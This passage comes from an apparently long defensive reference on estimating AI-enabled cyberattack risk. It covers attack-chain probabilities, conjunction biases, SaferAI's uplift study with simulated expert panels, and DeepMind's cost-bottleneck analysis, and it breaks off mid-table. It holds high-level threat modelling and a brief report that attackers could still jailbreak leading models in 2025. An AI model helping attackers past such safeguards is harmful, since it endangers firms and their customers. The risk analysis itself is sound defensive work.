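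> The attack *spreads* from the portal to the office network through one administrator account that works on both. Antivirus, network divisions and online backups all *fail* because the attacker can use that account. A weekly copy on a disconnected drive *holds*; staff restored it in March, in four days. The files can be *recovered*, with up to a week's work lost, but the secrecy of customer records cannot be recovered once copies leave the network.

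With this entry, the two-week stoppage at the top of the sheet no longer follows. Either something else has to go wrong to cause it, such as an unreadable drive, or the firm is better protected against encryption than the planner assumed and should worry more about the stolen records. The original form would not have led the planner to notice this, because it has no blank for a defence that works.

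### How the questions lead the analyst

That missing blank is one of several features of the form that lead analysts towards a disastrous outcome. "How does initial success compound?" assumes that it does, "When does it become unstoppable?" assumes that it will, and calling the breach "the first domino" suggests that the rest must fall. An analyst can answer all of these honestly and still produce a story in which nobody stops the attack. The form also has no line for recovery, which for most small firms determines whether they stay in business.

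By first asking which AI capability makes the attack possible, BlueDot Impact subtly treats capability as the cause. AI models became much better at attacking networks during 2026, yet attacks did not rise in step. In late September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). At the start of November, experts had still not observed a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. That could be the start of the surge, or it could partly be existing attackers switching to AI tools.

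Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* offers one explanation for such a delay. More capable AI should substantially increase the number of attacks only if it helps with every step that limits them, the extra attacks don't provoke a crackdown, and defenders don't benefit as much. The paper's chains also end with making money from the attack, a step that the four-phase template omits.

The group wants money, so it picks a firm that can afford a ransom and would lose heavily if it stopped working. A spy agency with the same model and the same access would probably encrypt nothing and hope to stay for years, so the whole last phase would be different. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to change attackers' speed and scale much more than their goals. Other methods do account for motive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic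 AI Risks* (2025) lists intent as the first of its seven dimensions of risk.

The replacement questions below are this reference's own proposal. Nobody has tested whether they lead to better plans.

| BlueDot Impact's wording | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|
| (no question) | Who attacks, what do they want, and why would they choose this target? |
| What AI capability makes this attack possible? | What could this attacker do without AI, and which steps does AI make faster, cheaper or more reliable? |
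| Access method, with four options | Which models could this attacker use today, by any route, and at what cost? |
| Would anyone notice at this stage? | Who would notice, within how many hours, and what could they do about it? |
| How does initial success compound? | What does the attacker need next, and what happens if that fails? |
| List 3 defences that should work but don't | Which defences apply here? What evidence is there that each one holds or fails, and could one weakness defeat several? |
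| When does it become unstoppable? | Is there a moment after which the target cannot recover? If not, how long does recovery take, and what stays lost? |

One argument for keeping the original questions is that the proposed wording may prompt reassuring answers. Its only safeguard is the request for evidence, so "the backups work" should not count without the date of a restore test.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

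Better questions bring a difficulty of their own. Each usable entry above is more specific than the vague one it replaced, and a more specific story is less likely to come true. Compare two predictions:

- A ransomware attack stops the firm from trading for two weeks next year.
- A criminal group uses an open-weight model to enter through the unpatched customer portal on a Friday night, deletes the online backups, and stops the firm from trading for two weeks next year.

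Whenever the second comes true, so does the first, but the first can also come true in other ways, such as through a stolen password. So the second cannot be more probable, though it may well feel more probable because it explains how the event could happen. Psychologists call the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone the conjunction fallacy.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then judged which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second. The description sounds more like a feminist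 than a bank teller, so adding the feminism makes the statement fit better, even though it rules out every bank teller who isn't a feminist.

Another of their experiments is closer to threat planning. In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both that suspension *and* a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and with that reason the forecasters judged the suspension more than three times as likely. Nearly every step in an attack chain supplies a reason for a later step in the same way.

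Critics have mostly focused on the Linda problem. Some readers may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out that reading by adding "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the error, so misreading explains only part of the effect. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argued that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", which would make their answer sensible. They also found that the error is much rarer when people are asked how many members of a group fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman had already seen this in a question about heart attacks, where 65% made the error when estimating percentages, but only 25% did when estimating how many men out of 100.

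Kahneman and Hertwig later ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001), they reported that counting did not reliably remove the error, and they continued to disagree about why. Charness, Karni and Levin repeated the Linda question in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (2010) and found the error in 58% of students who answered alone. The rate fell to about a third when a correct answer earned a small payment, and to roughly one in ten among paid groups of three.

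The error is real but smaller than the 85% figure suggests, and it shrinks when people count, confer or have something at stake. The objections about wording weaken the Istanbul result less, because each forecaster saw only one version and couldn't compare it with another. A manager who reads one finished scenario is in the same position. Philip Tetlock found something similar in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After political experts worked through detailed scenarios, the probabilities they gave the possible outcomes added up to well over 100%. None of these experiments involved attack chains, so we can only guess how much the effect distorts security planning.

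### Practical checks

The simplest precaution is to use the two versions for different jobs. The detailed story is good for finding gaps, such as the contractor's weekends. The analyst should use the plain statement of the harm to estimate how likely it is, and write that estimate down before starting on the story. If the estimate has risen by the end, the analyst should be able to name the new fact that raised it, such as the portal going three weeks without patches. If there is no such fact, the estimate rose only because the story was persuasive.

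It also helps to cross out details one at a time and ask whether the harm would still follow. Friday night matters only because nobody reads the alarms until Monday. The open-weight model hardly matters, because a resold account or a patient human could take its place. A detail the harm depends on may point to something worth fixing, while the others mainly make the story more vivid.

The most revealing exercise is to write versions in which the attack fails. They should start from the same group, model and firm, and be just as specific. In one, the contractor installs the patch on the third day, and the group's scan passes over the firm. In another, the group gets in on Friday night, the alarm reaches someone's phone, and that person disconnects the portal on Saturday morning. In a third, nobody notices until Monday, and the staff spend four days restoring files and the next month writing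 to customers about the stolen records.

If versions in which the attack fails are easy to write and rely on things the firm really does, the original story was one possibility among several. If the writer can make the attack fail only by inventing a phone alarm that doesn't exist, there is a gap in the defences. The second story should preferably be written by a colleague who hasn't seen the first, since the first writer will already half believe their own version.

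Finally, the analyst can phrase the question as a count, as in the heart-attack experiment. Out of 100 firms like this one, how many leave an internet-facing flaw unpatched for more than a week? How many of those firms would a group break into, and in how many of those break-ins would it reach the backups?

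## Estimating how likely the whole chain is

Suppose that 40 out of 100 firms leave an internet-facing flaw unpatched for more than a week. A group breaks into 10 of those 40, and reaches the backups in 3 of those 10. The chance for a random firm is then 40/100 × 10/40 × 3/10, or 3%. Each fraction counts only the firms that remain from the one before. That makes it a conditional probability, the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The same multiplication works for any chain in which the attacker needs every step:

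> chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

To turn this chance into an amount of harm, Murray and colleagues multiply it by three other factors:

> expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

"Expected" means the average over many possible years. A single firm loses nothing in most years, but in a bad year it may lose far more than the average.

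AI could affect all four factors. It could draw new people into crime, let each group attack more often, make each attempt more likely to work, or help the group extract a bigger ransom. Because the factors multiply, expected harm would be about five times as high if AI raised each one by half.

### Steps with several methods

When a step can involve several methods, the arithmetic depends on whether the step is an AND (the attacker needs them all), an OR (the attacker can try them all) or a CHOICE (the attacker can try only one). Suppose a flaw in the customer portal would let the group into 6% of firms, and a stolen password would let it into 4%. Suppose also that the two are independent, so having one weakness makes a firm no more likely to have the other.

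- **AND:** the chances multiply. 6% × 4% = 0.24%.
- **OR:** the chances add up, minus the overlap, because otherwise firms with both weaknesses would count twice. 6% + 4% − 0.24% = 9.76%.
- **CHOICE:** the result is an average, weighted by how often groups pick each method. If three groups in four go for the portal, it is 5.5%.

Marking this CHOICE as an OR would therefore nearly double the estimate. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a firm that patches slowly is probably careless with passwords too. If every firm with a stolen password also had the portal flaw, trying both methods would get the group into only 6% of firms.

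Some steps happen more than once. An intruder may have to move between machines three times before reaching anything valuable. If each move independently had an 80% chance of success, all three would succeed 51% of the time. But a trick that worked on the first machine will often work on the next two, so the real figure could be close to 80%. SaferAI asks its experts for a single number that covers every move. This means fewer questions, but experts have to combine the moves in their heads, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may make the experts' answers worse.

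### The ransomware group in numbers

The following invented figures describe a year of attacks on firms like the one in the example, some by groups that get useful help from AI and some by groups that don't.

| | With useful AI help | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Breaches | 60 (10% of attempts) | 20 (5% of attempts) | 80 |
| Successful escalations | 18 (30% of breaches) | 4 (20% of breaches) | 22 |

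An analyst who follows the four-phase template would probably multiply 60% for access, 10% for the breach and 30% for escalation. That gives 1.8%, or 18 successes in 1,000 attempts. This estimate leaves out the four attacks that succeed without AI, because the template includes access to AI as a necessary step in every attack.

AI did not cause all 18 successes either. Without it, an attempt succeeds 1% of the time (5% × 20%), so the same 600 attempts would have produced 6 successes. AI therefore adds 12, raising the total for all 1,000 attempts that year from 10 to 22. This assumes that the groups with AI are otherwise like those without it. If the most skilled groups adopt AI first, some of the difference is due to their skill.

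Suppose the 1,000 attempts come from 50 groups making 20 attempts each, and that each success costs the victim $500,000. Expected harm is then $11 million a year, compared with $5 million at baseline. If AI also let each group make 30 attempts, there would be 33 successes and $16.5 million of harm. SaferAI would call the 2.2-fold rise in the success rate "efficacy uplift" and the 1.5-fold rise in attempts "volume uplift".

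### Dividing up the gain from AI

AI raises an attempt's chance of success from 1% to 3%. It doubles the chance of a breach and multiplies the chance of escalation by 1.5. A defender may want to know how much of the threefold gain comes from each step, but simple subtraction can't determine that.

If the analyst adds AI's help with the breach first, the chance of success rises from 1% to 2%, and help with escalation then raises it to 3%. Each step seems to account for half of the gain. If the analyst adds the help with escalation first, the chance rises from 1% to 1.5%, and help with the breach then raises it to 3%, so the breach seems to account for three quarters of the gain.

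Logarithms remove this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. Log 2 plus log 1.5 equals log 3, in whichever order the analyst adds them:

> breach: log 2 ÷ log 3 = 63%
>
> escalation: log 1.5 ÷ log 3 = 37%

Murray and colleagues divide up uplift in the same way. They use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. They apply the method to the logarithm of the total risk, where the order makes no difference.

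The shares show where AI has helped attackers most in relative terms, but not how large the gain is. A 3% rise in the success rate could split 63 to 37 just as a threefold rise does, and hardly anyone would need to act on the smaller rise.

### Why conditioning matters

In these calculations, 30% is the chance of escalation at firms the group has already entered. An analyst could easily arrive at a different 30% by asking how often escalation would succeed at an average firm. The mistake sounds minor, but suppose that a fifth of firms have weak security and the rest are strong:

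| | Weak firms (20%) | Strong firms (80%) | Average over all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach | 40% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Chance of escalation once inside | 80% | 17.5% | 30% |
| Chance of both | 32% | 0.44% | 6.75% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 3%, less than half the true figure of 6.75%. In 1,000 attempts, the group breaks into 80 weak firms and 20 strong ones, so weak firms make up four fifths of the breached firms, though they are only a fifth of the total. Escalation then succeeds at 64 of the weak firms and 3 or 4 of the strong ones, or 67.5% of all breaches. The analyst should have multiplied 10% by this rate.

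Conditioning can also lower an estimate. A noisy break-in may put the firm's staff on alert, making escalation harder than on an ordinary day.

A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each factor to the factors that depend on it, with probabilities attached. Here "weak firm" would be a factor with arrows to both the breach and the escalation. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), whose *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that simpler models of cyber risk often treat factors as independent, or nearly so, and miss the links between them. Analysts can also update a network as test results and incidents come in. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks partly for that reason, as a way to measure whether a risk has crossed a limit. The drawback is that every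 arrow requires more probability estimates, and Jackson and colleagues note that well-calibrated ones are hard to get from experts.

SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, though fairly sparse ones. Each step depends on how capable the AI is and on success at the previous step. Success at the previous step implies success at every earlier one, because any failure would have ended the attack. The network has no separate factor for weak firms, so experts have to account for them when they imagine an intruder who has already reached a given step.

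### The multiple-stage fallacy

People may be bad at this kind of imagining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that long chains of estimates tend to make real possibilities look negligible. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

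Yudkowsky identifies three errors that can produce such a result:

- Forecasters condition too little. Anyone who imagines Trump winning four stages should also imagine having been wrong about Trump's appeal, and it is hard to revise a belief that far for a merely hypothetical surprise.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat optional stages as necessary.
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so every extra stage drags the product down. A sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding stages.

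The preference for moderate numbers is a particular danger when estimating attack chains. SaferAI's models could have up to 14 steps, one for each tactic in ATT&CK at the time. If attackers pass each of 14 steps 95% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 49% of the time. If they pass each step 80% of the time, it succeeds 4% of the time, about one-eleventh as often. Few experts could say with confidence which of those two rates is right for an experienced group at a given step.

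Yudkowsky most harshly criticised a post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman replied that his estimates had been conditional all along, as a footnote explained. He added that there was only one serious route to revival, so the model had left out no important alternatives. He accepted that imagining a string of successes is hard, and that a first version had given too much weight to "other" reasons for failure. But he argued that the method makes people think through the steps and works fairly well in business, where companies routinely estimate how many customers will complete each stage of a purchase and multiply the results.

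Commenters on Yudkowsky's text also objected that the name is ambiguous. It could mean that breaking an event into stages is a mistake, or that people make mistakes when they do so. One commenter quoted a former participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting contest, who recalled its top forecasters using staged estimates all the time. A later wiki article, *Multiple stage fallacy*, is also less critical of Silver. A low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's win surprised many people. The more likely error was to assume that a candidate who had already won four stages would have no more than an even chance at each of the next two.

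The conjunction fallacy biases estimates in the opposite direction. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) discusses a similar claim, that people fail to multiply the probabilities of independent events.

The critics of the name seem right, because the multiplication formula is true. But Yudkowsky is right about how people fill it in, and the risk of error is greatest for attacks that nobody has carried out. An analyst whose 14 steps imply that one ransomware attempt in a million succeeds will soon notice that firms report attacks every week. For a novel attack, there are no such reports to check the estimate against, and a tiny estimate may persuade people to stop worrying.

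Analysts can partly check their estimates by treating several steps as one. For instance, they can estimate how often an intruder who has entered the portal ends up controlling the network, and compare that with the product of the separate estimates. If the two differ greatly, one of them needs revising. It also helps to leave out steps that attackers practically never fail. SaferAI does this, and sometimes sets preparation steps to 100%, reasoning that a group that can't prepare never makes an attempt.

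### How SaferAI got its numbers

SaferAI wanted estimates that would still be useful when new AI models came out, so it tied them to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and SaferAI ranked their difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each step of an attack, experts took a particular benchmark task and supposed it was the hardest one an AI could solve more than nine times out of ten. They then estimated how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI would be to succeed at the step.

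SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small company. That scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had 50 questions to answer. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those limits. They then discussed one another's reasoning in an online workshop and answered again, a method called a Delphi study.

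For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI relied on its simulated experts, five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One human expert checked all their answers for implausible ones.

To save time, SaferAI did not ask about steps that attackers already passed at least 85% of the time without AI. Omitting one such step makes little difference, because going from 85% to 100% raises overall success by less than a fifth. But the same improvement across five steps could multiply overall success by up to 2.25, so the omissions could matter in a long chain.

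The baseline figures came from past incidents, published statistics and expert review. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues report testing the review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities one expert had to check, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one reviewer catching three planted errors is little evidence of whether the other nine numbers were right. SaferAI also worries that reviewers who see a finished model will stay too close to its figures.

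The last stage was Monte Carlo sampling, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round it picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Drawing all the values in a round from one expert preserves the disagreement between experts, because an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces very high results that would mostly disappear if the computer mixed answers from different experts.

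### Uplift in seven of nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of October 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for hobbyists sending fraudulent messages. The fraud result should be treated with caution because neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts had to guess from an AI's hacking scores how well it would write a scam.

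The main cause of the increases varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the damage or the chance of success. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought that attackers who tried more often would run short of infrastructure or attract the police. AI raised the number of groups attacking small companies with ransomware, and their successes, but had little effect on attacks against large companies. So the results gave no clear sign that ransomware groups would use AI to move on to larger companies.

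In the remaining two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, expected harm fell below the baseline. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. That may have been true in 2025, but SaferAI also attributes the drop to the estimates themselves, because the baseline ranges were often very lopsided and the simulated experts gave narrower, more even ones.

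A made-up case shows how this lowers the result. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the baseline values are 2, 10 and 198, the average is 40. A simulated expert who expects AI to help might answer 6, 12 and 24, which gives an average of 13. The most likely value has gone up, but the average has fallen by about two thirds. Neither of the two falls is therefore evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

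The report is also inconsistent about which steps AI helps most. Its summary names three ATT&CK tactics: initial access (getting in), execution (running malicious code) and impact (for example, encrypting files). The body adds lateral movement (spreading to other machines) and privilege escalation (gaining an administrator's powers). For a small firm, these two tactics are central to the escalation phase, so a manager who read only the summary might spend too little on dividing up the network. Neither list is very reliable, because initial access was among the steps that gained most from AI in some scenarios, while in others its chance of success fell.

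### Human and simulated experts

SaferAI compared human and simulated experts on the small-company scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, two gaps of 70% make the total eleven times lower. The human experts' estimates of total uplift could be more than ten times the simulated ones.

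If the humans were right, the results for the other eight scenarios may be much too low. Murray and colleagues consider this possible, but the human estimates also have problems. A few very high estimates pulled their average above the interquartile range. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a number three times lower. SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's view. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so some were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed.

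*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the human experts' ransomware exercise with panels played by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also worked on SaferAI's study.) The panels agreed with the humans on most questions and differed most on open-ended counts. Lorenz and Fritz traced one systematic gap to a question that did not make clear which conditions the estimate should assume. The answers became consistent when they reworded the question and asked again, so part of the apparent disagreement about AI came from different readings of those conditions.

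They also tested simulated panels on questions with known answers, such as how an AI agent had scored on Cybench when the panel could see other agents' scores. The two models' average errors were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, far better than guessing the average score. That skill is useful, but predicting what criminals will do is a very different task, and those predictions can't be checked against known answers.

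### What the estimates leave out

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and four of their simplifications matter most here.

SaferAI's model gives attackers better AI but assumes that firms go on patching, monitoring and making backups as before. The team reasons that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That may justify modelling a delay in the defenders' response, but hardly justifies leaving it out entirely.

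It also assumed that every attacker has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. In the running example, that would mean 1,000 attempts with a 3% chance of success, or 30 successes instead of 22. SaferAI defends the assumption by pointing out that attackers could still jailbreak leading models in 2025. It says a later version could multiply by the chance of getting access. That version would also need to count attacks by people who don't get access, as the running example shows.

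In these estimates, each step counts as either a success or a failure. If a group encrypts half of a firm's machines, that has to be counted as a success or a failure, although half might be enough to make the firm pay. An intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who leaves none, even though the traces make the next step harder.

Fourth, the estimates probably give too little weight to extreme losses. SaferAI asked experts for a best guess and a plausible range, and people find it hard to include rare disasters in such answers. If one successful attack in a thousand spread through a software supplier and caused $1 billion of damage, that would add $1 million to the average cost of a success, tripling the $500,000 in the running example. With 22 successes a year, such a disaster would happen about once in 45 years, so most experts would never have seen one. Murray and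 colleagues suggest modelling these losses separately. They add that some decision-makers would rather know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount than the average harm.

Other methods have gaps too. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues, several of whom are on SaferAI's team, find no consensus on what that is.

### Where the two benchmarks stand now

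SaferAI's assessment of "current" AI is now more than a year old. For Cybench, it used a model that solved 55% of the tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had run Claude Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 tasks and that the model had solved each one on all ten tries. Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about what leading models can do.

BountyBench, which Stanford AI Lab helped to create, scores AI separately on detecting, exploiting and patching flaws. SaferAI gave the best AI's score as 12.5%, which was the detection score of OpenAI's Codex agent. According to a table reproduced by Vaughan (2026), the same agent scored 47.5% on exploiting flaws and 90% on patching them. The ransomware group in SaferAI's scenario uses flaws that are already public, so the exploitation score seems closer to what the group needs. The study may therefore have started from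 too low an estimate of AI's ability, even for 2025.

Detection has improved greatly since then. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a specialised system that found 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws, while general coding agents found 27 to 31. Researchers scored each system by matching its reports to known flaws, so the scores are not directly comparable with the 12.5%. The highest earlier detection rate the paper cites is 20%.

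SaferAI also calculated total risk for a "saturated" case, in which AI can reliably solve everything in both benchmarks, and found it significantly higher than with 2025 AI. The saturated case was hypothetical when the study came out, but it now describes leading models better than the 2025 case does, so anyone using the study should start with it.

However, saturated benchmarks can't measure further progress. A model that had a perfect Cybench score in April and one that can break into AISI's hardest simulated network would get the same risk estimate. SaferAI's rules require benchmarks on which the best models still score well below the maximum, and Cybench no longer qualifies.

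Replacement tests exist, but they may not last long either. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that tests meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months". Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes how tests near their maximum score made a much stronger leading model look similar to its rival. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends test networks with active defenders, which would also measure something SaferAI's estimates leave out.

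Each new benchmark would need new expert estimates, and a human panel can take months to produce them for a single scenario. By then the best models may have outgrown the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz see this as a reason to use simulated panels, which can update their estimates whenever the evidence changes. Simulated panels would work best for probabilities, on which they already agree fairly well with human experts. Their estimates of how many attackers there are and how much damage those attackers do could still be ten times too low.

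## Finding the step that holds attackers back

Each ransomware group in the worked example made 20 attempts a year. It would presumably have earned more from 40, so something held it back. The bottleneck is the step that takes attackers the most time, skill or money, and so limits how often they attack. An analyst who finds it knows which AI abilities to watch, because a model that speeds up an easy step will change little.

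SaferAI's breakdown of uplift by tactic addresses where AI helps attackers most, not which step holds them back. If a group lacks people who can take over a network, AI could let it write emails ten times faster without adding any successful attacks.

### What each stage of an attack costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a detailed method for finding bottlenecks in March 2025. They started from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, by attackers from over 20 countries. Many were mundane, such as looking up known software flaws or making a scam email more persuasive. The team added records of real break-ins and chose seven attack types that were common, harmful and likely to benefit from AI:

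- phishing
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a service until it fails
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input fields
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about
- cross-site scripting, which plants hostile code in a web page that other people visit

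They compare the list to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. Analysts would estimate the cost of each stage of each attack, test AI models on the expensive stages, and track how the costs change.

Ten of Google's offensive security specialists studied 13 notorious attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet and WannaCry. They estimated how many days and how much money each stage would take if a Google security expert of median skill repeated the attack without AI. The team valued labour at $500,000 a year and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total. The last column below, which is not in the paper, recalculates the shares for a hypothetical AI that does all the weaponisation at no cost.

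| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost | Average cost | Share if weaponisation were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 | – |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 | 30% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 | 27% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 | 15% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 | 13% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 | 10% |
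| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 | 5% |

If these averages described a single attack, making weaponisation free would cut the attack's cost by 36%, so the same budget would pay for about 1.6 attacks instead of one. Exploitation and delivery would then pass the 10% line, even though their own costs had not changed.

The averages depend heavily on which attacks are included. Without SolarWinds, an espionage campaign that came to light in 2020, the average cost of the last stage drops from $525,000 to $16,500. The team also chose these attacks because they were disasters. Our ransomware group rents its malware from a larger gang, which already does much of the work at the most common bottleneck.

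### When rare skills become cheap

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cybersecurity is that it could sharply cut the cost of attack stages that used to need rare skill. Finding a zero-day flaw can take an expert months, which has kept such attacks mostly in the hands of well-funded groups. If AI did the work in hours, many more groups could afford these attacks.

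A saving of 36% understates this danger because it applies to a Google expert who could do the work without AI. A group with no such expert may be unable to afford the work at all, so cheap AI would give it capability uplift as well as a saving.

In May 2026, Google reported the first attacker it had seen with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and the criminals planned to use it on a mass scale. Their mistakes in using it probably interfered with that plan, and Google thinks its discovery of the plan may also have helped stop them. Obtaining a zero-day exploit, once a rare step, had become possible for this group, but the attack still seems to have failed at a later step.

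### Eleven challenges out of fifty

To see how far AI could already cut costs, Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental Google model, on 50 hacking challenges. The security company Pattern Labs had kept the challenges private, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each challenge, the model had 30 commands to find a piece of text hidden in a target system.

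Gemini solved 11 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made simple syntax errors or got stuck trying small variations on one idea.

| Skill | Solve rate | Counts that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding detection and blame) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
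| Exploiting flaws | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The paper gives only percentages, so the counts in the last column are inferred. If each challenge tested a single skill, they are the only counts that match the percentages and add up to 11 out of 50. The exploitation score would then come from one solved challenge, and solving a second would have doubled it. With so few challenges, the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 30% for exploitation and from 16% to 68% for operational security.

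The paper turns its results into a coloured map of where AI might reduce costs, with attack types down the side and stages across the top. Defenders could use such a map to decide what to examine first. But the map omits cross-site scripting, one of the seven attack types, and the paper gives no formula for converting a solve rate into a saving in money or time.

Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that Gemini could not give attackers breakthrough abilities. They also warned that AI evaluations paid too little attention to evasion, where the model had done comparatively well.

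These results are out of date. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, has since scored GPT-6 Astra at 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and 52% on evasion, which reverses the earlier order. Because the tasks differ, the rise from 40% to 52% on evasion may not reflect a real change, but the rise in exploitation is far too large to dismiss for that reason.

Other tests of finding flaws gave similar results. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. By April 2026, deSouza (2026), a senior Google executive, had written in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that general-purpose models can excel at this work without being specially designed for it. A defender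 who assumed the 2025 scores would hold would have prepared for AI to help intruders hide, but would not have expected it to help them get in.

### Why there are not twice as many attacks

Murray and colleagues reworked DeepMind's list because they objected that phishing is only one step of an attack. The same objection applies to SQL injection and cross-site scripting, and often to zero-day exploits. A ransomware group could get in by any of these routes and would then have to do the same work to take over the network and get paid. DeepMind's map follows each attack type through all seven stages, but its categories still encourage analysts to think about how attackers get in.

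Golden Gate Institute also notes that DeepMind leaves out "softer" work at the end of the attack chain, such as money laundering. The institute starts its own analysis by asking why criminals who carry out, say, 1,000 attacks a week don't carry out 2,000. Some dampener must limit the number, and the institute describes two kinds. With decreasing returns, each extra attack is harder than the last, for instance because the easy victims run out. With a thermostatic effect, more attacks provoke a reaction, such as a police crackdown or better training for staff.

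Suppose the ransomware group has enough people each month to break into 12 firms, take over 5 networks and negotiate with 2 victims. It can then complete 2 attacks a month. If AI triples the number of break-ins or takeovers, the total stays at 2. If AI handles the negotiations instead, the total rises to 5, and taking over networks becomes the bottleneck.

In this example, help benefits the attackers only if it speeds up the slowest step, whereas in DeepMind's cost model a saving at any step benefits them. The difference depends on whether the group can move people between jobs. If the staff who used to break in can learn to negotiate, the group can use the time saved on break-ins for more negotiation. Real groups can probably move people between jobs to some extent, but not freely.

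The institute has published forecasts for two kinds of attack, flooding and targeted phishing. Its analyses of website breaches, state attacks on infrastructure and attacks through software suppliers are still to come.

| Attack | What limits it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
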